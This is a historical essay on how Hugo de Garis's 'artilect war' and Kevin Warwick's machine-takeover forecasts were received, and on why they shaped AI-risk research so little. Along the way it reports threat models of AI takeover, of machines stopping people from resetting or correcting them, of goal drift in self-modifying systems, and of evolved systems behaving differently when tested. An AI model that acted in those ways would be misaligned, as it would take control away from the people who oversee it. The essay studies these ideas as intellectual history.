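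Moss joked that it was all the fault of Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in *Wired* that April that people should give up some research on AI, genetics and nanotechnology. On 22 June, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that de Garis had been doing the same long before Joy. He had the impression that it was "all just a game" to both men, who seemed to enjoy getting in front of cameras and "acting concerned". He saw no sign that either man cared about preventing the disasters they foresaw, and thought they had chosen their remedies for dramatic effect.

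Yudkowsky was judging de Garis's motives from a distance, and the evidence about them is mixed. De Garis first published his warning in 1989, before any film crew was interested, but he already knew from his masculism campaign how to get journalists' attention. His later efforts to be heard could have come from fear or vanity. Yudkowsky's criticism of the remedies was better supported, since de Garis had offered little beyond a public debate.

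Anders Sandberg made a more interesting criticism, which Moss quoted on 24 June. He thought de Garis was exaggerating the problem and "possibly worsening" it by describing the conflict in such a cartoonish way. Such a description could easily make things worse. If builders of AI come to believe that their opponents intend to kill them, they have a reason to arm themselves and work in secret, which gives their opponents a reason to attack. De Garis's own Cosmists arm themselves for this reason. His audience was probably too small for him to start such a conflict, but the objection applies to anyone who tells two groups that they are bound to fight.

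Sandberg nevertheless gave de Garis credit for trying to think ahead about what AI would mean. Moss thought this too generous, because a war killing billions did not address the philosophical questions. He also thought part of the supposed threat was only that the new intelligence would be artificial, an objection he regarded as needless discrimination.

The same day, Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, tried to move the discussion on. He wrote that nobody could say whether the first AI would kill everyone or "upload" everyone, meaning copy their minds into computers. He thought the questions still worth discussing were how much of the risk people could manage, how the rest compared with the risk of not developing AI, and whom one would prefer to see develop it first. None of these questions depends on a war between two camps, and people were still asking them long after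 the list had stopped talking about de Garis.

He had admirers there too. In October 2000, one member assumed that military AI would progress slowly if de Garis wasn't working on it, because it would lack "the best". J. R. Molloy replied that he looked forward to the time "when we become Artilects", applying de Garis's term for machines that might exterminate people to what he hoped people would become. In January 2001, a member asked the name of a researcher he had seen on television predicting the end of the human race. Sandberg identified him as de Garis and called the work "Very nice research with a high gosh-factor", then began to qualify the praise.

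By August 2002 the tone was affectionate and tired. Broderick introduced de Garis's account of the end of the CBM by asking, "Is he a dud?", and answered that de Garis was now an associate professor in Utah. At the promise of a second machine in a few years, Broderick complained about "that damned receding Spike", his name for the moment when technological change becomes too fast to follow.

### Goertzel and the AGI conference

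Ben Goertzel did more than any other AI researcher to bring de Garis into contact with other researchers. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, written in about 2001, Goertzel recalls a colleague asking whether de Garis was "truly insane or not"; Goertzel's own verdict was "Certainly not".

He did not believe the artilect war would happen. He doubted there would be another world war, but if one came, he expected people to fight it over religion, money and national pride. He did think the disagreement about AI was real and would become a large part of public debate, mixed in with more familiar disputes. His forecast has so far been closer to events than de Garis's.

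Goertzel was struck by the conflict between de Garis's work and his beliefs. He contrasted de Garis with Joy and the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who had warned the public about technologies only indirectly related to their own work. De Garis was building brains while telling people that brain building might destroy the world. Goertzel called him "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" but admired his courage in taking on large moral questions, which he thought most of de Garis's colleagues avoided by working on narrow problems.

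In 2001, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI also published de Garis's essay on building gods or exterminators, but Kurzweil did not share his outlook. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and was far more optimistic about the result.

Goertzel later helped to establish the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), for AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person. At the first AGI conference, in Memphis in March 2008, de Garis contributed the paper with the rising curve of war deaths and predicted that "species dominance" would govern world politics later in the century. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* came out of the same conference. The small meeting therefore included both de Garis's fear that a machine's values would drift and the best-known argument that a capable machine would guard its values. It is unclear whether the two men discussed the question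 there.

Goertzel and de Garis also worked together. In 2008 they published a software design for a humanoid robot at Xiamen, and in 2010 they helped write a two-part survey of artificial brain projects around the world. De Garis said afterwards that they shared essentially the same vision, in which humanity is a stepping stone to artilects, but he did not share Goertzel's optimism that the transition would be peaceful.

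### The dispute over Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a machine designed to have lasting good will towards humans, and for the attempt to work out how to build one. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) set out the design features he thought such a machine would need. One of his ideas was that the machine should treat its goals as an imperfect description of what its makers wanted, so that it would accept correction as useful information instead of resisting it as an attack.

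Yudkowsky had been discussing the problem with Goertzel before that. In October 2000 he told the Extropians that the two were exchanging comments on SL4, a smaller mailing list for people who took superhuman AI for granted. Goertzel imagined an AI that would grow more intelligent slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that this might happen very fast, or at least that it made sense to design for that case.

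In the same message, he passed on an example from Minsky. An AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an unproved statement about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop people from interfering with its work. The danger differs from that of de Garis's artilect because this machine's goal isn't a bad one and never changes. Yudkowsky already regarded the example as elementary and complained that Minsky had got no further.

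The message does not mention de Garis. Two searches for posts about him on SL4 found nothing, possibly because the searches were poor.

De Garis openly attacked the programme in August 2012, in an essay for *H+ Magazine*, which belonged to an organisation of transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. According to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), he called it "ridiculous" and "intellectually contemptible" to suppose that a machine could stay friendly through every change it made to itself. He gave five reasons, which vary a good deal in quality.

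De Garis called one of his objections "the tail wagging the dog". People would have to be clever enough to anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times above them, and he thought it naive to believe that they were. Yudkowsky had an answer to this in print. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, or they would have been champions themselves, but they knew it would look for winning moves because they had built it to. Similarly, a designer might know a superior mind's goal without knowing how it would get there. But checkmate has an exact definition, and nobody in 2012 could define lasting good will towards humans nearly as well. Yudkowsky himself said that this was the hard part.

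Two more of de Garis's reasons concern the black-box systems of his own field. He expected engineers to build future AI as huge brain-like neural networks, inevitably with the help of genetic algorithms. In his view, nobody could find out what such a machine would do except by running it, and by then it would be too late.

Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he described neural networks as opaque and evolutionary programming as unsuited in principle to Friendly AI. He wrote that evolved code mostly does what its makers ask under the conditions they tested, but may also do other things. Both men therefore believed that nobody could guarantee how an evolved brain would behave. Yudkowsky concluded that people should build AI in some other way, which de Garis thought they would not do.

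De Garis's prediction was more accurate here, up to a point. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks, trained rather than evolved, that their makers can only partly explain. But he was too quick to say that once a machine is running, it is too late. Engineers can first run it in a restricted setting, as they do with aircraft engines. That works only if the machine behaves the same way outside the test, and Charles Ofria's simulated organisms, for example, had evolved to behave differently when tested.

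De Garis's worry about cosmic rays is the easiest to answer. He feared that they would damage molecular-scale circuits and so turn a friendly machine into an unfriendly one. Suppose the machine stores its goals in a million bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any day. With a single copy, the goals will suffer about one error a day. With three copies, which the machine compares every night and corrects by majority vote, an error gets through only when two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. The chance of that is about 3 in a trillion per bit, or 3 in a million for all the bits, which works out to one error in roughly 900 years. Five copies would stretch this to hundreds of millions of years. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that the comparing circuit works, but engineers know how to deal with this kind of damage.

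De Garis's remaining reason was political. He argued that Terran politicians would never allow anyone to build an artilect, so what the Singularity Institute said about making one safe did not matter, and money spent on the institute was wasted. 33rd Square described this as by far the weakest of the five reasons, because someone with the will and the means will break any such law. The argument is also hard to reconcile with de Garis's own forecast that the Cosmists would build artilects in secret. If he was right, it would matter a great deal whether they knew how to make a friendly one.

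33rd Square was otherwise sympathetic. It conceded that friendly AI might well be impossible, but said it would be foolish to move towards artilects without trying to make them friendly.

The essay also criticised the transhumanists. In a passage that another blog reposted, *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned* (de Garis, 2012) objected that they hoped to improve people when the coming technology would dwarf them. De Garis wrote that a cubic millimetre of sand had a quintillion (10^18) times the computing capacity of a human brain. The figure follows roughly from his assumptions about an asteroid-sized computer and, like that earlier estimate, is an upper limit that nobody knows how to reach.

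This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes to keep up with machines by joining them, including Warwick. It has little bearing on Friendly AI, because Yudkowsky accepted that machines might far surpass people and therefore wanted to ensure the machines' good will beforehand.

Goertzel disagreed with both of them. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, August 2008) discusses what he called "goal drift", the unintended change of goals in a machine that rewrites its own code. This is much the same danger that de Garis had described in 1989, and Goertzel admitted that he had not solved it. He had been the Singularity Institute's director of research and stayed on as an adviser after giving up the title. But in an October 2010 post carried on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he rejected what he called the Singularity Institute's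 "Scary Idea", that anyone who advanced towards AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He thought its supporters had never given a rigorous argument for it, and that researchers would learn more about safety by building early systems and studying them.

| | Can people make a superhuman machine's good will last? | What should they do? |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis | No | Debate whether to build it, while research continues |
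| Yudkowsky | Perhaps, with a design made for the purpose | Solve that problem before building it |
| Goertzel | Probably, though without proof | Build simpler systems and learn from them |

No direct reply from Yudkowsky to the 2012 essay has turned up. Others on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of his writing, had discussed de Garis around the time he retired. One member asked what Yudkowsky thought of the artilect war. Another asked whether de Garis had justified the forecast, since it sounded to him like storytelling. A harsher commenter called the forecast silly, because Luddites had never had much power, and said that de Garis had made a fuss about the end of the world to raise money for his machines. He added that the Singularity Institute was doing much the same.

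The member who had raised the subject then improved on de Garis's scenario. He could imagine a state treating another's secret plan to let an AI improve itself without limit as grounds for war, and asked what an Israeli prime minister would do on learning that an Iranian project was two months away from doing so. His version keeps de Garis's first strike but drops the philosophical motive. No government has ever gone to war over the destiny of intelligence in the universe, but some have attacked other countries' nuclear reactors for reasons like the one he described.

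### Warwick's publicity

Sian Griffiths sat between Warwick and the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin at the Edinburgh Book Festival in 2000. Griffiths wrote in Times Higher Education that Dworkin made a remark about mad scientists when Warwick described his plan to link his nerves to his wife's. He ignored the remark and won the audience over by explaining that a similar device had let a paralysed patient move a computer cursor.

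Griffiths thought Warwick had a much harder time persuading people that computers would take over. She wrote that he pushed his arguments to "sensational extremes", which had "done him no favours" among more cautious colleagues. She wondered whether this was because of his background, since he had come to university after a telephone apprenticeship and had little patience with the establishment. But she liked him and thought universities would be more fun with more professors like him. She was not neutral, having edited a book to which he contributed.

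The quarrel peaked that December, when Warwick gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a yearly series for young people that began in 1825. He called his series *The Rise of Robots* and brought the Seven Dwarfs and Hissing Sid. Before the lectures began, the computer scientist Simon Colton objected to the choice in the same article that mocked the chip in Warwick's arm. Colton wrote that Warwick "is not a spokesman for our subject" and that giving him such a platform endangered the public's view of science. Colton's own research was on creativity in computers, and he felt that AI researchers had earned the use of words like "creativity" through real scientific work, while Warwick was now applying them freely.

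Most of the letters that followed took Warwick's side. Ralph Rayner, who had attended every lecture with his youngest son, found them balanced, thought-provoking and not at all sensationalist. Colton had written before hearing the lectures, so Rayner was better placed to judge them. But Colton's complaint was mostly about Warwick's record, and good lectures would not have settled it.

The technology website The Register nicknamed Warwick "Captain Cyborg". In August 2002, after the murder of two schoolgirls in the English village of Soham, he reportedly offered to implant a tracking device in an 11-year-old girl. Many worried parents approved, children's charities raised ethical objections, and the plan went no further.

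In June 2014 Warwick announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for human in a typed conversation. Ten of 30 judges had taken it for a person after five minutes. The organisers required more than 30%, so nine would not have been enough. The program pretended to be a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its bad English and ignorance. Warwick could fairly say that the judges had been free to raise any topic, unlike in some earlier contests. Critics such as Mike Masnick, an American technology writer, still thought he had badly oversold the result to the press.

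Warwick's defenders usually praised what he did for science education. In 2005 a group of MPs introduced a motion in the British Parliament congratulating him on attracting students to science. Engineering bodies gave him medals, including the Mountbatten Medal in 2008. This recognition is some evidence against the charge that he harmed the public standing of science, but it has no bearing on whether machines will take control.

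The criticism of Warwick's publicity does not settle that question either. It gives readers a reason to be careful with claims that rest mainly on his word, such as how clever a robot was or how historic an experiment was. His argument that people cannot switch off a system they depend on does not rely on his testimony, so readers can check it themselves.

The AI-risk community seems to have said little about Warwick. The only direct response found is an exchange on the Extropians list in October 1999, when Jim Fehlinger posted the passage about human labourers and Finney objected to it. Nick Bostrom, one of the founders of the field, knew of Warwick, since they appeared together at the World Science Festival in New York in 2009. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes a "giant cheesecake fallacy" that applies to Warwick, whether or not Yudkowsky had him in mind. A superhuman machine could build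 enormous cheesecakes, but the future won't necessarily be full of them, because the machine would also need a motive to build them. Warwick's argument has much the same gap, since he concludes that machines will dominate people from the premise that they will be able to.

### De Garis as a religious prophet

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil, de Garis and others had adopted the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, good and evil are at war, believers feel like strangers in a corrupt world, and history is about to end in a new world where the saved live in perfected bodies. In Geraci's reading of the AI version, machine intelligence brings about the new world and minds leave their biological bodies.

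De Garis probably would not have minded the comparison to religion, since he himself called Cosmism a scientist's religion. His story resembles a religious apocalypse in having two camps, a final battle and godlike beings at the end, but it fits poorly in other ways. In an apocalypse, the faithful are assured that they are on the right side and will be saved. De Garis could not decide which side was right, and he thought the artilects might exterminate the Cosmists along with everybody else. Warwick's later position is a better match in some respects, because it holds that people are doomed if they stay as they are and can escape by transforming their bodies.

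James Hughes (2012), writing in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, traces such hopes back to the first humans capable of abstract thought, who he says were already imagining ways to improve their lives radically. Hughes was also the executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, so he partly belonged to the tradition he was describing.

A religious pattern can explain why a forecast appeals to people, or why a writer finds it natural to describe the future as a battle between two sides. It can also make the forecast weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, then hears a prominent builder predict one. If some builder was bound to predict it whether or not the danger was real, because people have always told stories like this, the reader should stay at 5%. If such a prediction is one and a half times as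 likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 7%.

Geraci's comparison can't show that de Garis's forecast is false. People who warned of nuclear war in the 1950s also spoke of the end of the world, and the bombs were real. Whether a self-modifying machine may lose its regard for humans, as de Garis claims, depends on how such machines work.

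## Why did the warnings have so little influence?

Newspapers and television gave de Garis and Warwick a large audience, but the researchers who later studied the dangers of AI took little from either man. The best-supported explanation is that neither left other researchers a problem to work on. Earlier writers had also made most of the same points. Comparing the two men with others who had similar faults weakens explanations that blame de Garis's failed brain project or Warwick's love of publicity.

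### Who cites them?

Hardly any warnings about AI had much effect on research in the 1990s. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a 2023 book chapter on the history of the field, describes most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative. De Garis and Warwick should therefore be compared with other people who wrote about the subject at around the same time.

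Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, running from 1863 to 1993. Luke Muehlhauser was then the head of the Singularity Institute. He names neither de Garis nor Warwick. Warwick's absence means nothing, since his book came out in 1997. De Garis's essays of 1989 and 1990 fall within the period, but Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete and listed only ideas that were new when they appeared. Most of what the two men said would have failed that test:

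| Claim | Who made it | Earlier version in the works Muehlhauser lists |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will replace humans as the dominant species | Both | Samuel Butler, 1863 |
| People will fight a war over whether to allow such machines | De Garis | Butler, 1872 |
| Intelligent machines will produce still more intelligent ones | De Garis | I. J. Good, 1959 |
| Rivalry between countries will push them to let machines decide | Both | C. M. Cade, 1966 |
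| People will not be able simply to switch the machines off | Warwick | Good, 1970 |
| Experts should meet to discuss the danger | De Garis | Good, 1970 |
| A machine that changes itself at random may lose its regard for humans | De Garis | None |

Even the artilect war has a precedent in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" kills half the population and the anti-machinists win. De Garis predicted far more deaths and gave reasons drawn from computing, but his two camps are much like Butler's.

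The last row is de Garis's best claim to a place in Muehlhauser's timeline, because none of the entries covers a machine that gradually loses its concern for people as it rebuilds itself. Muehlhauser may not have known the essay, or may have thought the idea too minor to include. When a reader doubted that the timeline had been worth the effort, Muehlhauser replied that there had always been a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, and that he had found none.

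Three years later, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) did cite both men, in a list of 18 works whose authors thought AI might cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. The survey reviewed proposals for dealing with dangerous AI and gave more than 300 references. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, so a researcher at the organisation whose programme de Garis had attacked helped to preserve his views.

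Sotala and Yampolskiy cite one work by de Garis, *The Artilect War*, and discuss three of its claims:

- Under the heading "Let them kill us", they give his argument that the end of humanity might not matter on a cosmic scale. They reply that it treats intelligence as the same thing as value, and that highly intelligent machines might not even be conscious.
- They mention his war, next to a similar forecast by the lawyer George Annas and colleagues, who expected genetic engineering to lead to war between ordinary people and "posthumans".
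- They answer his objection to merging with machines, that the electronic part would swamp the human part, by saying that this depends on the design. An artificial extension built on the same principles as the brain might leave a person's values roughly as they were.

They cite three works by Warwick, two of them about cyborgs and robots with biological brains. They cite the third, the 1998 edition of his book on machine takeover, for the point that a machine may stop people from resetting it. They give Good's warning about this first and add that Warwick "makes a similar point".

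Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey shows that they knew about both men and thought their opinions worth recording, but not that anyone built on the two men's work. A survey meant to introduce newcomers to a field will include many people whom few others read. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite none of de Garis's technical papers, even where they discuss evolved AI. They credit other authors when they warn that artificial evolution may produce a machine that behaves correctly in tests and unpredictably elsewhere, although de Garis could have supplied an example from his own laboratory.

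In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring the subject to a wide readership, Bostrom asks how people might build a "seed" AI, a program that starts small and improves itself, and survive the result. He also uses evolved circuits to show how a blind search can meet a target in a way nobody intended. This was de Garis's own field, but Bostrom's examples are Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator and the accidental radio that Bird and Layzell described. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, looks back to Butler, Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Neither book's argument depends on anything de Garis or Warwick wrote, even if its notes cite them in passing.

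Recent histories also borrow from older ones. LessWrong's *history of ai risk thought*, as it stood in July 2026, summarises Muehlhauser's series and, like it, begins with Butler. A writer who starts from Muehlhauser won't find de Garis there, so an omission from an early list can last a long time.

### Two people to compare them with

Hans Moravec and Bill Joy each had some of the traits that people have blamed for the neglect of de Garis and Warwick. Moravec built robots and welcomed machine successors. Joy did not work on AI, and his reputation on this subject rests on his *Wired* essay of April 2000.

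| | De Garis | Warwick | Moravec | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built learning machines or robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Made a forecast that failed by its date | Yes | Yes | Yes | None with a near date |
| Addressed the general public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wanted machines to succeed humans | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Works that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The last row shows why citation counts can mislead. Joy has one citation, the same as de Garis, although Sotala and Yampolskiy call Joy's article "much-discussed". Warwick has almost as many as Moravec, but the citations serve different purposes. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Moravec for an estimate of the brain's computing power, for the proposal that taxes on machine industry could support people who no longer had work, and for the idea of copying human minds into computers. They could use all of these in some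 way in their own argument.

### Did missed promises discredit them?

If the warnings had little influence because of broken promises, researchers would have been interested at first and lost interest when the deadlines passed. De Garis did set deadlines. According to website text that Broderick copied out in December 1997, de Garis planned to multiply his artificial brain and its staff by ten every two years, reaching a million modules and 200 engineers in 2001–2002. By the end of that period, he had lost the only machine he had used in Brussels and was starting again in Utah.

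By the time Starlab went bankrupt, de Garis's warning had been in print for 12 years. He had published it in *AI Magazine*, which goes to members of the main American association of AI researchers, so the people best placed to respond could have read it. No line of research is known to have come from it in those years. Researchers did not take up Warwick's argument either in the five years between his book and 2002, when he expected cat-level robots.

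Moravec also made a forecast that failed. In *Scientific American* in 1999, he wrote that he expected robots as big as people, with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard, by 2010. People kept reading him, but he had also earned respect for technical work that was useful whether or not his forecasts were right. For his doctorate he worked on the Stanford Cart, a robot that used a television camera to find its way through a cluttered obstacle course. He also helped develop occupancy grids, maps that give the probability that each square contains an obstacle, which became a standard tool in robotics.

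Missed promises may have done more harm later. In February 2014, the journalist Martin Robbins quoted Warwick's old forecasts in *Vice* as examples of "extravagant claims" that had damaged the reputation of robots for decades. De Garis lost the one thing that might have given his opinions special weight when the CAM-Brain Machine failed. Missed promises therefore explain some of the later indifference, but not the silence of the first ten years.

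### Did people distrust a builder who warned?

An audience might reasonably doubt a man who says he fears a machine but keeps building it. John Durant raised this doubt about Warwick, and Ben Goertzel raised it about de Garis. People who want to prevent human extinction would probably also ignore someone who is partly in favour of it.

Moravec's career counts against both suggestions. In *Mind Children* he wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but argued that people had very little choice but to build them, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or another accident would destroy a culture that had not grown powerful enough to cope. Muehlhauser, who ran an institute devoted to making AI safe, gave this argument its own entry in the timeline, even though Moravec built robots and wanted to hurry despite the danger he saw. The heads of AI companies who signed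 the 2023 extinction statement and kept building AI have not lost their audience either.

The conflict did affect how others remembered de Garis. Sotala and Yampolskiy pair him with the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who argued that human extinction would not matter because people treat each other and other species so badly. A reader who knew de Garis only from that paragraph would think he advocated extinction and would not know that he had nightmares about it. He had invited the mistake by arguing each side's case so energetically. A clearer message might have reached more people, though this is a guess.

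### Did publicity cost them their standing?

Some of Warwick's colleagues resented his publicity, as Simon Colton's protest before the Christmas Lectures shows. De Garis had a reputation too. Goertzel subtitled his profile *Hugo de Garis* "Mad Scientist, Brain Builder, Visionary Pessimist", and reported that de Garis didn't mind being told he looked like a mad scientist, as many people had told him. Goertzel meant the description kindly and wished there were more mad scientists like him, but a cautious professor would have taken it as a reason to stay away.

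It is much harder to show that this changed what researchers worked on. There is no known case of someone who took the danger seriously in the 1990s but avoided the subject because of Warwick. Most AI researchers did not take it seriously, whoever raised it. As late as 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that mainstream academic opinion did not consider AGI a serious threat. If Warwick had stayed off television, he would probably have irritated his colleagues less, but they would probably still have ignored the argument.

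Joy's essay appeared in a magazine without peer review, and people discussed it for years. He is an imperfect comparison, because he had no colleagues in AI who might have felt misrepresented. Moravec did have such colleagues. He wrote popular books in which the robot descendants of humanity spread through space, and in January 1999 the philosopher Colin McGinn complained in *The New York Times* that he wrote "bizarre, confused, incomprehensible things about consciousness". Moravec remained influential despite the ridicule, which suggests that wild ideas and bad reviews don't by themselves end a scholar's influence.

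### Did they leave anyone a problem to work on?

A warning can make people anxious without giving researchers a question they can work on. If this was the obstacle, authors who posed such a question should have influenced research more than those who didn't, regardless of how famous they were.

Stephen Omohundro and de Garis both contributed papers to the AGI conference of March 2008, which allows a nearly controlled comparison. Other people could ask which machines Omohundro's argument about goal preservation applied to, try to prove it, or try to design an exception. Sotala and Yampolskiy rely on the argument repeatedly and cite attempts to get around it. They do not cite de Garis's paper, which contained his curve of war deaths. Readers could dispute the curve, but it gave them no experiment or proof to attempt. The comparison is limited because it covers only one pair of papers and Omohundro's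 argument was also better.

Joy, by contrast, was very famous but had no technical programme. Consistent with this explanation, he started a public argument but no known line of research into controlling intelligent machines. He is associated with the proposal that people should relinquish the technology, an approach Sotala and Yampolskiy do not consider viable. Thompson was not warning anybody, but he had described his one small circuit so exactly that Bostrom could use it as evidence 17 years later.

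De Garis's equipment was another obstacle. When Goertzel wrote his profile, only four CAM-Brain Machines existed and a new one cost about $400,000. Even a sympathetic researcher could not easily have used one to test whether evolved modules became less predictable as more of them were joined together. Warwick's small robots were much cheaper, but learning to avoid a wall has no obvious connection with the takeover he predicted.

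In 1989 de Garis raised the good question of whether a machine's regard for people could last while the machine rebuilt itself. By 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy had written a section on machines that would prove, before each change to their own code, that the change left their goals intact. They pointed out that such a machine would also have to prove that it would keep making these checks. De Garis never treated the question as something to investigate. He declared that the answer was no, and if he was right, the only decision left was whether to build the machines. Researchers who call a problem impossible mostly attract opponents, not the help they would get by calling it hard.

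Warwick did have a research programme on his implants, and others worked on it with him, but it did not help anyone trying to control a machine that was not connected to a person.

Good's experience shows that a workable question is not always enough. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the implications of superhuman machines, and he hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. Little happened, and Yudkowsky did not help found the Singularity Institute until 2000. Money and other organisations came later still. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, places the start of the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and several research centres in a period when famous people such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates were also speaking about the danger. A young researcher who wanted to follow de Garis in 1995 would have had trouble finding funding.

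### Did the risk community expect a different kind of machine?

Many people in the early AI-risk community expected dangerous AI to be a program that somebody designed and that then rewrote its own code, like Bostrom's seed AI. Yudkowsky thought neural networks and evolved programs were the wrong way to build a friendly machine, and Sotala and Yampolskiy called themselves "very skeptical" of methods such as artificial evolution because they give people only crude control over a machine's goals. One possible explanation is that the community ignored de Garis because he had chosen what it saw as the wrong technology.

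But these authors objected to evolution as a way of making AI safe. They did not think evolved machines were harmless, and on that point they agreed with de Garis. They also paid attention to evolved systems when someone else supplied the evidence, as Bostrom did with the circuits. Roman Yampolskiy later published an analysis of evolutionary algorithms called *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*

Warwick's case makes the explanation look even weaker. His argument that people cannot switch off a system they depend on applies equally to a designed program, an evolved network or an ordinary computer that runs the banks. Even if the community had been waiting for designed code, it could have used the argument unchanged. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that people might become unable to reset an AGI they had come to rely on, but they do not attribute this point to Warwick.

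The explanation also implies that interest in de Garis should have revived after about 2012, when trained neural networks began to outperform other methods in one field after another. There is no clear sign that it did, although only a systematic count of citations could rule out a revival. It is still plausible that a different technical outlook made the community less curious about his machine, but there is little evidence for this, and nobody in the community is known to have given it as a reason.

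### Had others said it already?

If earlier writers had made the warnings unnecessary, we would expect later authors to cite de Garis or Warwick only for points that nobody else had made. Sotala and Yampolskiy roughly do this. They cite de Garis for the artilect war and for the argument about humanity's cosmic unimportance. He is one of four sources, the earliest being Cade's 1966 book, for the more ordinary claim that limiting research in one country may encourage another to go faster. They cite Warwick after Good on resetting a machine.

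Even older sources had more famous authors, and a writer who can quote Turing on the subject has little reason to quote Warwick. In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) traced the idea of artificial superintelligence to Good and Turing. In 1951, 46 years before Warwick's book, Turing discussed turning off the machines' power "at strategic moments" and thought that people should feel greatly humbled even if this worked.

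The existence of earlier warnings explains why later authors could do without de Garis, but not why they preferred Vernor Vinge. Vinge gave his talk to NASA in 1993, four years after de Garis's magazine article, and repeated much of what Good had said, but his version became a standard reference. He already had readers from his novels, he popularised the word "singularity" for the coming change, and his essay was short and free to read online. Any of these may have helped, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

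Moravec published *Mind Children* only a year before de Garis's article, so he had little advantage in timing, but his contribution was more specific. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite his estimate that the brain performs about 10^14 operations a second alongside Bostrom's figure of 10^17, and a researcher can investigate why the two differ by a factor of a thousand. De Garis also had an estimate, but he used it to show how small a person would seem beside an artilect, while Moravec used his to predict when an affordable computer would match a brain, which many more people wanted to know.

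### Resemblance and descent

Some present-day research resembles the warnings of de Garis and Warwick. Engineers study neural networks whose workings they cannot explain, ask whether a system will keep its goals as it changes, and worry that competition will make companies and governments careless. The resemblance does not show that the two men founded this work, because people often arrive at the same idea separately or take it from a common source, and the writings of Butler, Turing and Good were already available to everyone.

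The best evidence that one writer influenced another is a citation or an acknowledgement. Joy, for example, wrote in his essay that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Moravec's writings had alarmed him, so Moravec clearly influenced him. A borrowed feature, such as an unusual word, can also reveal a source. Researchers took "intelligence explosion" from Good, "singularity" from Vinge and "Friendly AI" from Yudkowsky, but de Garis's "artilect" and "gigadeath" never became standard terms. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, two years after he and de Garis had worked together, but "Cosmist" is weaker evidence of influence because the name also belongs to a Russian philosophical movement that began in the 19th century.

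Research on opaque networks didn't depend on earlier work, because anyone who has to explain a mistake made by a large network they trained will run into the problem of opacity, as de Garis did with his modules. The engineers who began looking inside image-recognition networks in the 2010s had a practical reason to do so, and no evidence has emerged that his work influenced theirs.

On goal change, at least, de Garis could plausibly have influenced Goertzel. The two were working together in the year Goertzel wrote his paper on "goal drift", so they must have had opportunities to discuss it. But Goertzel had been exchanging ideas with Yudkowsky for years before that and could have reached the question without de Garis, and no acknowledgement settles the matter.

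Bostrom is a harder case because his central fear is so similar to theirs. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes it, in its simplest form, as the evolutionary fear that a smarter competitor may outmatch humanity, as humans have outmatched gorillas. Warwick and de Garis had both described the danger in much the same way. The article traces *Superintelligence* to ideas that Bostrom encountered as a young man when he joined the transhumanists. Muehlhauser says that ideas Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public first appeared on the Extropians mailing list, where members were discussing de Garis by 1996.

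The people who shaped the field therefore had access to de Garis's views. But they were also reading Moravec and Vinge, and what they wrote about de Garis was mostly criticism or gossip about his machine. Wilks argues that science fiction also helped to motivate the revival of superintelligence in Bostrom's book, and Butler's machinists and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*, were more familiar than the artilect.

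De Garis's clearest documented influence concerns races to develop AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite *The Artilect War* for the claim that if AGI promises a great advantage to whoever has it first, limits on research may lead some countries to speed up. They then describe a scenario from the economist James Miller, in which a nation that is losing the race launches a nuclear attack to stop its rival. Researchers who later reviewed the field have referred readers to Sotala and Yampolskiy for the older literature, so recent work on AI safety can be traced back to de Garis through citations. This connection is slight, and Sotala and Yampolskiy would have had the argument without de Garis, since Cade had made the same point about rivalry in 1966.
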